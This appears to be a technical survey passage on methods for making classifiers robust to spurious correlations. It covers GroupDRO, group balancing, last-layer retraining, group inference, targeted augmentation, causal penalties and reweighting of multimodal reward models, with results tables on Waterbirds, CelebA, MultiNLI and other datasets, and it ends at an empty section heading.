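On the Waterbirds dataset, GroupDRO, which trains with group labels, has raised accuracy on the hardest group by 2 to 28 points over standard training (ERM), depending on the study. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made the dataset by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto pictures of forests, lakes and oceans. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and about 95% of the training images show the bird on the matching background.

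| Group | Training images | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 73.0% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 3.8% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 22.0% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 1.2% |

A model that uses only the background classifies 95% of these images correctly, but its worst-group accuracy is zero because it misclassifies every image in the two small groups. Correcting these errors does little to reduce the average loss that ERM minimizes. Even misclassifying all 56 waterbirds on land lowers average accuracy by only 1.2 points.

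### How GroupDRO works

GroupDRO minimizes the loss of whichever group has the highest loss:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_g R_g(\theta)\;=\;\min_\theta\ \max_{q}\ \sum_g q_g R_g(\theta)$$

Here $R_g$ is the average loss in group $g$, and the weights $q_g$ are at least zero and add up to 1. The two forms are equal because the sum is largest when all the weight is on the worst group. For the same reason, the loss on any mixture of the four groups is at most the worst group's loss.

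Sagawa and colleagues don't switch abruptly to the worst group at each step, because they found that this made training unstable. They adjust the weights gradually:

1. Pick a group at random and draw a training example from it.
2. Multiply that group's weight by $e^{\eta\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the loss on the example and $\eta$ is a step size.
3. Rescale all the weights so that they add up to 1.
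4. Update the network as usual, but multiply the gradient by the group's weight.

Suppose all four weights are 0.25, $\eta$ is 0.1, and the example is a waterbird on land with a loss of 2. Its group's weight rises to $0.25\times e^{0.2}\approx0.305$, and rescaling then brings it to 0.289 and the other three to 0.237. If this group's loss stayed at 2 and the other groups' losses at 0.1, ten updates for each group would raise its weight to 0.69. The extra calculations add less than 5% to the training time, and the finished network needs only the image.

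### Why it needs strong regularization

Like the invariance penalties, GroupDRO loses its effect when a large network memorizes its training data, including all 56 waterbirds on land, because there is then no worst group left to emphasize. Sagawa and colleagues prevented this in two ways, either by penalizing large parameters 10,000 times as strongly as usual or by stopping after one pass through the data. These are the test accuracies on Waterbirds:

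| Training | ERM, average | ERM, worst group | GroupDRO, average | GroupDRO, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual settings | 97.3 | 60.0 | 97.4 | 76.9 |
| Strong parameter penalty | 95.7 | 21.3 | 96.6 | 84.6 |
| One pass | 93.8 | 6.7 | 93.2 | 86.0 |

Regularization improves worst-group accuracy for GroupDRO but lowers it for ERM. When a network can't fit every image, ERM sacrifices accuracy on the rare groups. With the strong penalty, ERM's worst-group accuracy was only 35.7% even on the training data, compared with 97.5% for GroupDRO. On CelebA, where the task is to recognize blond hair in celebrity portraits and blond men are the rare group, both methods had a worst-group accuracy of 41.1% with the usual settings. With a strong penalty, GroupDRO rose to 86.7% and ERM fell to 37.8%.

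Small groups also tend to do worse at test than in training. With the strong penalty, GroupDRO's accuracy dropped by 15.4 points between training and test in the smallest Waterbirds group (waterbirds on land) and by 1.0 point in the largest (landbirds on land). Sagawa and colleagues therefore added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the group's size and $C$ is a tunable constant. At $C=2$, this adds 0.27 to the smallest group's loss and 0.03 to the largest group's. The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% but lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

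### Why the published gains differ

Two later studies repeated the comparison. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) gave each method 50 random hyperparameter settings. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared 20 methods on 12 datasets with 16 settings each. Both included two text datasets. In MultiNLI, a model decides whether one sentence contradicts another, and words such as "never" are the false cue. In CivilComments, a model detects toxic comments, and mentions of groups such as women or Muslims can mislead it.

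| Dataset | Study | ERM, worst group | GroupDRO, worst group | Gain | ERM, average | GroupDRO, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Sagawa and colleagues | 63.7 | 91.4 | 27.7 | 97.0 | 93.5 |
| | Yang and colleagues | 69.1 | 78.6 | 9.5 | 84.1 | 88.8 |
| | Idrissi and colleagues | 85.5 | 87.1 | 1.6 | – | – |
| CelebA | Sagawa and colleagues | 47.8 | 88.9 | 41.1 | 94.9 | 92.9 |
| | Yang and colleagues | 62.6 | 89.0 | 26.4 | 95.1 | 91.4 |
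| | Idrissi and colleagues | 79.7 | 86.9 | 7.2 | – | – |
| CivilComments | Yang and colleagues | 63.7 | 70.6 | 6.9 | 85.4 | 81.8 |
| | Idrissi and colleagues | 61.3 | 69.9 | 8.6 | – | – |
| MultiNLI | Sagawa and colleagues | 66.4 | 77.7 | 11.3 | 82.8 | 81.4 |
| | Yang and colleagues | 66.8 | 76.0 | 9.2 | 80.9 | 81.1 |
| | Idrissi and colleagues | 67.6 | 78.0 | 10.4 | – | – |

The gain on the two text datasets is similar in every study, at 7 to 11 points. On the two image datasets, it depends heavily on the baseline. The Waterbirds scores of 69.1 for ERM and 91.4 for GroupDRO come from different studies, and no study measured the 22-point gain between them.

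Tuning explains much of the difference. Sagawa and colleagues tried three penalty strengths for ERM with a fixed batch size of 128. Idrissi and colleagues also varied the learning rate and batch size, and their best ERM model on Waterbirds used batches of four images. Yang and colleagues' lower GroupDRO score of 78.6 probably has a similar cause, because their search didn't vary the parameter penalty and the score is close to the 76.9 that Sagawa and colleagues found with the usual penalty. Yang and colleagues also chose the models in the table by worst-group accuracy on the test set, which is a form of oracle selection.

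The average accuracies on Waterbirds differ because the two studies weight the test groups differently. Half the test images of each kind of bird have the wrong background. Sagawa and colleagues weight the groups by their share of the training data, so the common groups dominate, while Yang and colleagues count every test image equally. GroupDRO therefore lowers average accuracy by 3.5 points in the first study and raises it by 4.7 in the second. On new images, it improves accuracy if the background stops being informative but reduces it if the images resemble the training data.

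### Balancing the groups

Someone with group labels can use them to balance the training data, without a new training objective. Subsampling discards images until every group is the same size as the smallest. On Waterbirds, that leaves 56 images per group, or 224 of the original 4,795. Reweighting keeps all the images but draws from each group equally often. Both methods then use ordinary ERM to train on data in which the background no longer predicts the bird.

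Idrissi and colleagues compared both with GroupDRO. These are worst-group accuracies:

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 85.5 | 79.7 | 61.3 | 67.6 | 73.5 |
| Reweighted groups | 87.6 | 84.3 | 72.0 | 69.6 | 78.4 |
| Subsampled groups | 89.1 | 85.6 | 71.8 | 68.9 | 78.8 |
| GroupDRO | 87.1 | 86.9 | 69.9 | 78.0 | 80.5 |

GroupDRO's lead over subsampling comes entirely from MultiNLI. On the other three datasets, subsampling averages 82.2 and GroupDRO 81.3, and Idrissi and colleagues found no statistically significant difference among the methods that use group labels. Subsampling also took 5 minutes per pass through the data, compared with 39 for GroupDRO.

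MultiNLI differs because its false cue is rare. Only about 7% of the training examples contain one of the negation words, so a model has to learn other features anyway. Subsampling removes the cue but discards about 96% of the data. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that GroupDRO does better because it can apply a milder correction. Sagawa and colleagues had found that reweighting did worse than ERM on this dataset, with a worst-group accuracy of 64.8% against 66.4%.

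Reweighting needs regularization for much the same reason as GroupDRO. If a linear classifier can separate the classes perfectly, long training with log loss leads to the widest-margin boundary, whatever positive weights the examples have. Subsampling can change that boundary because it removes some of the examples that determine it. When Idrissi and colleagues limited their comparison to weakly regularized models, subsampling lost 1.5 points of worst-group accuracy, reweighting 12 and GroupDRO 10.3. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves that, under certain conditions, discarding data improves the worst-group error of a widest-margin classifier when extreme examples are fairly common. A large group is likely to contain more of these examples, which gives it more influence over the boundary.

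### Retraining only the last layer

Deep feature reweighting (DFR) needs group labels for only a small part of the data. It trains a network with ERM, freezes everything except the last layer, and retrains that layer on held-out data with equal numbers of examples from each group. This works if the network has learned to recognize both birds and backgrounds but its last layer gives too much weight to the background.

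With group labels, DFR reached a worst-group accuracy of 91.0% on Waterbirds and 90.4% on CelebA in Yang and colleagues' tests, against 78.6% and 89.0% for GroupDRO. When they balanced only the classes, without group labels, DFR still scored 89.0% on Waterbirds but only 73.7% on CelebA. The Waterbirds score probably stayed high because Sagawa and colleagues built the validation set, which DFR uses for retraining, to show each kind of bird equally often on land and water, so balancing the classes also balances the groups.

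Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, tested whether retraining helps for any reason other than balance. Earlier work had found gains even when the held-out data were as unbalanced as the training data. They first suspected that ERM pulls the features of each training class towards a single point, which would bias the last layer towards the large groups, and that fresh data would correct this. But when they measured the spread of the features, they found no sign of this collapse within the usual training time.

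They then varied the balance directly by removing images to set the ratio of small to large groups at values between 0.05 and 1. They did this separately for the training and held-out sets and kept the amount of data in each stage constant. The lowest ratio is close to that of Waterbirds, and a ratio of 1 on the held-out data corresponds to DFR. They also trained the ERM baseline on the held-out data to make the comparison fair.

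Retraining the last layer clearly beat ERM only when the held-out set was better balanced than the training set, and it did worse when the held-out set was less balanced. Its worst-group accuracy was close to that of an ERM network trained entirely at the held-out set's ratio. The two accuracies had a correlation above 0.9 across ratios on Waterbirds and CivilComments. MultiNLI was again an exception, because accuracy fell as the groups approached equal size. When the natural proportions were left unbalanced, retraining didn't improve on ERM on any of the four datasets.

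The gain therefore comes from the balanced data rather than training in two stages. DFR still has a practical advantage because it needs fewer labels than GroupDRO and retrains only one layer.

### Why domain labels buy less

When the labels identify domains instead of groups, GroupDRO does worse than ERM. In the DomainBed comparison by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, GroupDRO averaged 65.5% accuracy and ERM averaged 67.0%. DomainNet, where GroupDRO scored 33.7% and ERM scored 41.2%, accounts for 1.1 points of that 1.5-point gap.

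Part of the explanation is the result by Arjovsky and colleagues that worst-domain training amounts to a reweighted ERM. Their argument starts from a solution $\theta^*$ that minimizes the worst domain's loss, where no small change can lower the loss in all the worst domains at once. Under mild conditions, there are then weights $\lambda_d\ge0$, not all zero, for which the domains' gradients cancel:

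$$\sum_d \lambda_d\,\nabla R_d(\theta^*)=0$$

This is also the condition for $\theta^*$ to be a stationary point of the weighted loss $\sum_d\lambda_dR_d$, where small changes make almost no difference.

Sagawa and colleagues point out a limit to this argument. If the loss is convex, or bowl-shaped, GroupDRO's solution also minimizes the weighted loss. A neural network's loss isn't convex, so the solution can be a stationary point of the weighted loss but need not be a minimum. In an example with two data points, GroupDRO's solution has a worst-case loss of 0.6, while minimizing any weighted average of the two losses gives a worst-case loss of 1.0. Even when suitable weights exist, finding them is as hard as solving the original problem.

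The argument applies equally to groups and domains, but reweighting can achieve more with groups. No weighting of the two coloured-digit domains makes colour a worse cue than shape. In Waterbirds, however, weighting the four groups equally reduces the agreement between bird type and background from 95% to 50%.

Group labels would also let GroupDRO succeed on the coloured digits, where it fails with domain labels. If the colour of each training digit were recorded, the digits could be divided into four groups by colour and class label. The colour rule would be wrong on every image in two of the groups, while the shape rule would be wrong on 25% of the images in each group. Minimizing the worst group's error would then favour shape. Group labels help here because they are defined using the false cue, which the method would otherwise have to infer from the domain labels.

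Another difference is that the Waterbirds test set is a new mixture of the same four groups seen in training. GroupDRO's limit on the worst group's loss therefore also covers the test set, apart from the gap between training and test performance. The limit doesn't cover sketches in PACS when a model is trained on photos, paintings and cartoons, because sketches aren't a mixture of those three domains.

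Yang and colleagues' results fit this explanation. They trained the feature extractor normally and rebalanced only the classifier's training data, by group where group labels were available and by class otherwise. Worst-group accuracy rose by 8.1 points on datasets with a false cue and by 11.9 on datasets with rare classes, but fell by 0.4 on datasets whose test attributes were missing from training.

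Some DomainNet domains are also harder than others. A quick drawing can be difficult to recognize even for a model that uses the right features. GroupDRO would keep increasing the weight of such drawings and reducing the weight of other images, which may explain its large loss on this dataset.

### Guessing the groups

Labelling the background of every image is expensive, so several methods try to infer the groups. Just Train Twice (JTT) briefly trains an ERM model, then trains a second model on the same data with the images the first model got wrong repeated many times. This relies on the first model learning the false cue, so that its mistakes are mostly images where the cue points to the wrong class.

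Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, calculate how well this should work. Let $\rho$ be how often the background matches the bird, and $\epsilon$ how often the first model's prediction departs from the background. The share of images with a misleading background among its mistakes is

$$\frac{(1-\epsilon)(1-\rho)}{\epsilon\rho+(1-\epsilon)(1-\rho)}$$

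With $\rho=0.95$ and $\epsilon=0.02$, birds on mismatched backgrounds make up 72% of the first model's mistakes, compared with 5% of the training set. If each mistake then appears 20 times in the second round, the agreement between bird and background falls from 95% to about 57%, which is close to balanced. But the method is sensitive to $\epsilon$. If the first model's predictions disagree with the background 10% of the time, the 72% share drops to 32%.

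Environment inference for invariant learning (EIIL) splits the data to maximise an invariance penalty, then gives the groups to a method such as IRM or GroupDRO. On the coloured digits, the IRMv1 penalty on ERM's colour rule is 0.015 with the original training domains. If one domain contained all the images where colour agrees with the label and the other contained the rest, the penalty would be about 2.2. Maximising the penalty therefore tends to separate the images by whether colour agrees with the label.

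Neither method can work without an assumption about which cue is false. In their 2022 paper on ZIN, a method for learning invariant features without domain labels, Yong Lin and co-workers proved that it is impossible to identify the false cue from the pooled data alone.

For example, suppose features A and B each agree with the label 80% of the time, independently given the label. In one world, A's reliability is always 80%, while B's is 90% in half the data and 70% in the other half. In another world, the roles are reversed. The pooled data are identical in both worlds, so a method given only those data must return the same model, even though A is invariant in one world and B in the other. JTT and EIIL choose between such worlds by assuming that the false cue is the one ERM relies on first. If ERM has learned the true cue instead, they may treat it as the false one.

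### The labels used in tuning

JTT needs no group labels to train, but researchers usually choose its hyperparameters by worst-group accuracy on validation data, which does require them. Idrissi and colleagues measured what happens when they choose by average validation accuracy instead. The table gives worst-group accuracy, averaged over their four datasets:

| Method | Group labels in training | Tuned by average accuracy | Tuned by worst-group accuracy |
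|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 57.9 | 73.5 |
| JTT | No | 54.4 | 74.1 |
| Subsampled groups | Yes | 68.4 | 78.8 |
| GroupDRO | Yes | 65.6 | 80.5 |

Using group labels only to tune ERM adds 15.6 points. Using them only to train GroupDRO adds 7.7, or 10.5 with subsampling, and using them for both adds up to 22.6. Much of the gain from group labels therefore comes from choosing the right model, which can also help ERM. JTT beats ERM by 0.6 points when both have labelled validation data, and trails it by 3.5 when neither does.

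Yang and colleagues recovered most of the loss using only ordinary class labels, by stopping training when accuracy on the worst class was highest. Worst-group accuracy then averaged 2.4 points below what an oracle would have achieved, compared with 10.2 points when they used overall accuracy. This probably works because the hardest group often belongs to a rare class, as blond men and waterbirds on land do.

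With this rule and no group labels, GroupDRO treats each class as a group. It still beat ERM by 4.0 points on Waterbirds and 10.7 on CelebA, but trailed ERM by 1.7 points on CivilComments and 2.3 on MultiNLI. JTT scored 71.2% on Waterbirds, compared with 69.1% for ERM, and 48.3% on CelebA, compared with 57.6% for ERM.

Tuning is also unusually easy on Waterbirds because Sagawa and colleagues balanced the backgrounds in its validation set to avoid noisy accuracy estimates for rare groups. If the 1,199 validation images had the same proportions as the training set, only about 14 would show waterbirds on land. An accuracy of 80% measured on 14 images has a standard error of about 11 points, more than the difference between most of these methods. Sagawa and colleagues warn that tuning would be noisier in practice.

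Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested methods under these harder conditions, with small datasets and a false cue that was as strong in validation as in training. They compared GroupDRO and DFR with methods that use explanations of a network's decisions to correct it. The explanation-based methods generally did better, and the most consistent of them adds edited images to the training data. The validation sets had too few images from the rare groups for reliable tuning. They also tried to replace manual group labels with a tool that automatically clusters explanations of the network's decisions, but the tool worked poorly with complex features and very small groups.

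### When the labels miss a group

Group labels may also be incomplete or describe the wrong attribute. Sagawa and colleagues tested the effect of wrong attributes on CelebA by replacing the gender label with a lipstick label and adding four irrelevant attributes, such as eyeglasses. This gave 64 groups instead of four. GroupDRO's accuracy on the worst of the original groups fell from 86.7% to 78.9%, still far above ERM's 37.8%. GroupDRO can therefore still help when the labels describe a closely related attribute instead of the right one.

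A missing group is more dangerous. Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, prove that for any division of the data into groups, leaving out at least one of them has one of two consequences. Either ERM is already a best solution for the remaining groups, or some best solution for them does worse than ERM on the omitted group. The table gives an example with three groups of equal size:

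| Model | Error in known group 1 | Error in known group 2 | Error in omitted group | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 20% | 10% | 13.3% |
| B | 15% | 15% | 40% | 23.3% |

ERM picks A because its average error is lower. GroupDRO is given only the first two groups and picks B because its worst error on those groups is 15%, compared with 20% for A. The proof shows that this can harm an omitted group, but not that every omitted group suffers.

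Recent methods try to find the relevant groups without using group labels in training or validation. Garg and colleagues repeatedly sort images into easy and hard branches by whether the current model classifies them correctly, and train separate classifiers for the branches. The hard branches contained 82% of the landbirds on water and 73% of the blond men. They report worst-group accuracies that match or approach those of the best existing methods.

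Gourabathina and colleagues instead look for directions in the feature space where an ERM model's low-confidence errors concentrate, and correct the classifier only along those directions. Without group labels, this raised worst-group accuracy from 72.1% to 78.2% on intensive-care records, but by only 0.9 points on a registry of heart patients, where ERM already reached 93.3%. On the heart data, JTT did substantially worse than ERM, and so did AFR, a version of last-layer retraining that gives more weight to examples the model handles badly. A user without group labels may be unable to notice such a loss.

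## What can be gained when the kind of shift is known in advance?

Knowing which cue will fail can often help more than any specialized objective. In the original experiment on the coloured digits, standard training (ERM) on images converted to grey came within two points of the 75% ceiling and beat IRM.

Colour is easier to remove than most false cues. Replacing the background of a photo or the gender in a biography requires changing part of the input without damaging the rest. Other cues, such as the tone of a review, are spread throughout the text.

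### Editing the cue at test time

Editing the input can correct a language model that has learned a false cue, without retraining. In *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026) make one copy of each test input for every value the cue can take and average the model's predictions over the copies.

They tested this on six open-weight models and two tasks. One task was to judge whether a solution to a mathematics problem was correct, and the false cue was a closing remark such as "I think this solution is incorrect". The other was to tell attorneys from paralegals by their biographies, with gender as the false cue. They fine-tuned the models on data in which one value of the cue appeared in 95% of the examples of one class and 5% of the other, then reversed this link at test time.

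The table gives the AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random example of one class above a random example of the other. Guessing gives 0.5.

| | Mathematics | Occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model, original inputs | 0.062 | 0.271 |
| Same model, averaged over edited copies | 0.725 | 0.930 |
| Model fine-tuned on balanced data | 0.688 | 0.938 |

Editing did about as well as retraining on balanced data, except on mathematics when the fine-tuning covered the labels but not the input text, where it scored 0.676 against 0.791 for retraining. Editing also helped models that had no fine-tuning, raising their AUROC from 0.113 to 0.609 on mathematics but only from 0.762 to 0.792 on occupation.

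The method assumes that the label affects the text's content, that the cue is separate from this content, and that only the link between cue and label changes. A model that has learned the training distribution exactly then gives a copy with cue value $s$ these log-odds:

$$\text{log-odds}(x,s)=\text{log-odds}^*(x)+\ln\frac{P(s\mid Y=1)}{P(s\mid Y=0)}$$

The first term on the right depends only on the content. With frequencies of 95% and 5%, the second term is +2.94 for one gender and −2.94 for the other. If a biography's content suggests a 70% chance that its subject is an attorney, the model gives 98% for one copy and 11% for the other, an average of 54%. A biography whose content suggests 50% averages 50%. Averaging therefore ranks the two biographies correctly but leaves the model less confident than it should be. Matton and colleagues prove that any fixed weighting of the copies preserves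 the ranking. Weighting each copy by the probability the model assigns to its text can also restore the right confidence, but only if those probabilities reflect the training data.

### Randomizing only what misleads

With access to training, a researcher can randomize the false cue in the training data and then use ERM. Gao, Sagawa and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations*, argue that the choice of what to randomize matters, because some features that vary between domains are useful everywhere. For wildlife cameras, the features fall into four kinds:

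| | Helps to identify the animal at new cameras | Does not help |
|---|---|---|
| Similar at every camera | The animal's appearance | The direction it faces |
| Varies between cameras | The habitat | The particular trees in view |

Generic augmentation, such as flipping images, changes the direction the animal faces. Domain-invariant augmentation is meant to randomize everything that varies between cameras, including the habitat. Targeted augmentation randomizes the particular trees but keeps the habitat, because the habitat can help identify a blurred or half-hidden animal.

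Gao and colleagues designed one such augmentation for each of three datasets:

- **Wildlife cameras.** They cut out each animal and pasted it onto a background from another camera, but only one that had recorded the same species. The training set covers 243 cameras.
- **Tissue slides.** Hospitals stain their slides differently, so they varied the colours of the two stains at random and left the shapes of the cells alone. This is the Camelyon17 tumour dataset, with three training hospitals.
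- **Birdsong.** They cut out each call and mixed it into another recording from the same region, then varied the signal to imitate different microphone settings. The training set covers nine microphones.

The scores below are for new cameras, hospitals and microphones. They are accuracies for the tissue slides and macro F1 scores for the other two datasets. Macro F1 combines missed detections and false alarms and gives every species equal weight.

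| Method | Wildlife cameras | Tissue slides | Birdsong |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 30.2 | 65.2 | 27.8 |
| IRM | 27.8 | 62.4 | 28.3 |
| CORAL | 30.3 | 62.3 | 27.7 |
| ERM, best generic augmentation | 33.3 | 75.3 | 31.8 |
| ERM, targeted augmentation | 36.5 | 90.5 | 37.8 |

Targeted augmentation beat plain ERM by 6.3, 25.3 and 10.0 points on the camera, hospital and birdsong datasets, and beat the best generic augmentation by 3.2, 15.2 and 6.0. These differences are several times the standard errors. Every method had ten tuning runs, and Gao and colleagues never selected models on the test domains. They selected them on a separate set of cameras for the first dataset, a separate hospital for the second, and held-out training-domain data for birdsong.

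The comparison is still unequal because targeted augmentation used information the other methods lacked: outlines of the animals, the time and pitch of each bird call, and expert knowledge of staining. Its training objective was the same as ERM's, so the gain came from this information. IRM and CORAL, which had only domain labels, did not beat plain ERM by more than the margin of error.

Targeted augmentation adds less when the network is better pretrained. The smaller network used for the tissue slides started from random weights. When Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a large CLIP model instead, targeted augmentation raised accuracy on the slides only from 96.0% to 97.1%, and the wildlife score only from 43.5 to 45.5. On both datasets, CLIP without targeted augmentation also beat the smaller networks with it.

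### How many domains the knowledge saves

Gao and colleagues explain the gains with a linear model in which each domain has $p$ characteristics, only a few of which help predict the target. With few domains, a useless characteristic can match a useful one by chance. If the three cameras with a leaning tree all happen to stand in savanna, the tree seems to predict zebras. More images from the same cameras can't correct this.

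They measure the excess error in new domains, meaning the error beyond that of the best possible linear predictor. Let $A$ be the excess error of a model that ignores all domain-dependent features. With unlimited data from each of $D$ training domains, they prove the following:

| Training data | Expected excess error |
|---|---|
| Unaltered, or with generic augmentation | At least $A(1-D/p)$ if $D<p$ |
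| All domain-dependent features randomized | Exactly $A$ |
| Only the useless ones randomized | Shrinks roughly as $A\,(\ln D)/D$ |

The constant is $A=\tau^2\gamma^2\|\beta\|^2/(1+\gamma^2)$, where $\tau^2$ is the variance of a characteristic between domains, $\gamma^2$ is the ratio of that variance to the variance within a domain, and $\beta$ contains the effects of the useful characteristics on the target.

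Gao and colleagues ran simulations with 5 useful features, 500 useless ones and $\gamma^2=10$. With 200 domains, the formulas give an excess error of at least 60% of $A$ for ERM and at most about 6% for targeted augmentation. Randomizing the useless features leaves only 5 features to learn from the 200 domains, instead of 505. Rosenfeld and colleagues had found that IRM needs more domains than there are spurious features, but knowing which features are spurious removes much of that requirement.

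Randomizing too much did not erase the gains on the real datasets, although the theory suggests it can be worse than doing nothing. Gao and colleagues also pasted animals onto backgrounds from any camera and mixed bird calls into recordings from any region, which destroys information about habitat. Scores fell by 1.8 points for the wildlife cameras and 4.1 for birdsong but stayed well above ERM's. In simulations with only 5,000 examples, randomizing all the domain-dependent features also beat ERM when there were few domains.

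### How causal direction selects the penalty

When the cue is hard to edit but the training data record its value, a penalty can discourage the model from using it. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, show that the right penalty depends on what causes what. They want predictions that stay the same when only the cue changes. They derive conditions that a researcher can check in ordinary data, which don't contain the same review written in both a cheerful and a gloomy tone.

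Let $f(X)$ be the prediction, $Y$ the label and $Z$ the cue. If the label causes the features, the prediction should be independent of the cue among examples with the same label, written $f(X)\perp Z\mid Y$. If the features cause the label, and the label and cue share a hidden cause, the prediction should be independent of the cue across all examples, written $f(X)\perp Z$.

Pneumonia causes changes in an X-ray, so the label causes the features here. Suppose 90% of the women and 10% of the men in the training data have pneumonia. A perfect classifier flags far more women than men, so a penalty for overall dependence would penalize its correct predictions, much as feature matching did when one wildlife camera recorded more deer than another. Among patients with the same diagnosis, its predictions don't differ by sex, so the penalty within each label is zero.

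Votes on whether a review is helpful are an example of the opposite direction, because readers vote after reading the text. Suppose half of all reviews are well written, whatever their tone, and readers vote as follows:

| | Positive reviews | Negative reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Well written | 90% helpful | 50% helpful |
| Badly written | 50% helpful | 10% helpful |

A model that judges only the writing gives positive and negative reviews the same mix of scores, so it satisfies the overall condition. But among the helpful reviews, 64% of the positive ones and 83% of the negative ones are well written, because a negative review has to be better written to get a vote. A penalty applied within each label would therefore count against this model for ignoring tone.

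Causal direction alone doesn't always determine which condition to use. If the features cause the label but the link between label and cue comes from how someone selected the data, the right condition is the one applied within each label, provided the link is purely spurious.

Veitch and colleagues tested both penalties by fine-tuning BERT, a language model, on Amazon reviews of clothing, shoes and jewellery. One task was to predict helpfulness votes, and the other was to predict whether the product had a "Clothing" tag, which is a cause of the text. The cue in both tasks was sentiment, measured by star rating. They swapped positive and negative adjectives in the reviews and recorded how much the predictions changed. The matching penalty made the model less sensitive to the swaps in both tasks. In the clothing task, the mismatched penalty made it more sensitive.

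The matching penalty also gave the best accuracy when the link between sentiment and label changed, though it somewhat reduced accuracy on data similar to the training data. When sentiment and label agreed 30% of the time in training but 80% of the time at test, ERM predicted helpfulness worse than chance. On MultiNLI, where annotators wrote sentences to fit a given label, the penalty applied within each label improved worst-group accuracy, but the overall penalty didn't. Too strong a penalty made the model give the same answer to every input, which reduced worst-group accuracy to zero.

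These experiments are better evidence about which penalty to choose than about how far a penalty can beat ERM, because both penalties used labels for the cue, while the ERM baseline did not use them to rebalance its data.

### Combining a penalty with reweighting

Makar, Packer and colleagues (2021), in *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*, include that baseline. They consider labels that cause the features and a recorded cue $V$ that is correlated with the label but doesn't cause it. They give each training example the weight

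$$u(y,v)=\frac{P(y)\,P(v)}{P(y,v)}$$

so that label and cue become independent in the weighted data. A penalty for overall dependence then no longer conflicts with accurate prediction, and it can be applied without dividing the data by label.

They tested this on chest X-rays, with pneumonia as the label and sex as the cue. They sampled the training data so that 90% of the women, 10% of the men and 30% of all patients had pneumonia. The weights are 0.33 for a woman with pneumonia, 7 for a woman without it, 3 for a man with it and 0.78 for a man without it. In the weighted data, 30% of each sex has pneumonia.

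The table gives the AUROC on test patients with the same link between sex and pneumonia as in training, and on patients with no such link.

| Method | Same link | No link |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Overall penalty without weights | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Penalty within each label | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Weights only | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| Weights and overall penalty | 0.85 | 0.75 |

The full method beat ERM by 0.13 on the shifted patients, but this probably overstates the benefit, because ERM's scores varied widely over the five runs and it scored below the weighted model even without a shift. Weighting alone is a fairer baseline because it uses the same sex labels, and adding the penalty improves on it by 0.06. Applying the penalty within each label is also valid in theory, but Makar and colleagues suspect that small training batches contain too few examples of each label to estimate it reliably.

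The cue labels also help with model selection. Makar and colleagues first reject every model whose predictions depend detectably on the cue in the weighted validation data, then choose the most accurate of the rest. Unlike selection by training-domain validation accuracy alone, this procedure does not favor models that use the false cue. It also needs no data from the new domain.

Sampling groups equally can matter more than penalizing a network for relying on a false cue. Medina, Miñoza and Ibañez (2026), in *eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)*, train a second network to recognize the false cue and penalize the main network for relying on the same regions of the image. On the hard version of Spawrious, a set of generated dog pictures with new combinations of breed and background at test time, the best variant had a worst-group accuracy of 66.3% (standard deviation 8.7 points over three runs), against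 54.9% for ERM. A variant with a different measure of overlap scored only 38.0%. In a preliminary test on Waterbirds, the best variant's worst-group validation accuracy was 85.7% with equal sampling and 53.4% without it.

### Reward models that ignore the image

Sometimes the knowledge about the shift is less specific. In *The Devil Is in the Details*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) studied reward models, which score a language model's answers so that developers can train it or choose between its outputs. These reward models receive an image, a question and two answers, and should give the better answer a higher score. A reward model that can do this without the image has probably learned a shortcut in the text.

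Li and colleagues trained a model on each of three datasets and tested it on all three. Accuracy averaged 91.4% on the training dataset and 68.1% on the other two. Removing the images from both training and testing lowered accuracy on the training dataset by only 1.2 points on average. In one dataset, POVID, the bad answers are good answers with false details added, and a model can learn to recognize the additions from the wording. The model trained on POVID scored 100% on that dataset but 47.8% on RLHF-V, where people had corrected the answers.

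Their method trains a text-only model alongside the main one and gives each example the weight

$$\frac{L_{\mathrm{text}}}{L_{\mathrm{text}}+L}$$

where $L_{\mathrm{text}}$ is the text-only model's loss on the example and $L$ is the main model's loss. If the main loss is 0.4, an example that is easy from the text alone, with a loss of 0.1, has a weight of 0.2. An example with a text-only loss of 1.2 has a weight of 0.75. The main model therefore learns mostly from examples where the text is not enough. After training, the text-only model is no longer needed.

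This raised average accuracy on the unfamiliar datasets from 68.1% to 78.5% and lowered it on the familiar ones from 91.4% to 90.2%. The main experiment used a model with 8 billion parameters, and versions with 2 and 4 billion gained less (6.4 and 6.8 points). Both training methods used the same data and hyperparameters. Because each model was trained on a single dataset, methods such as IRM and CORAL would have had no domains to compare.

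The reweighting resembles Just Train Twice, which also uses one model's errors to weight the training examples for another. But Li and colleagues specify the false cue by withholding the image, instead of assuming that it is whatever ERM learns first. They don't need to label the shortcut in individual examples.

Reweighting also improved how well the reward model chose answers. On MM-Vet, a test of general visual skills, a model's answers scored 43.4 without selection. Using the standard reward model trained on RLHF-V to choose the best of 64 answers lowered the score to 39.9, while using the reweighted version raised it to 44.5.

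### Generated backgrounds and group labels

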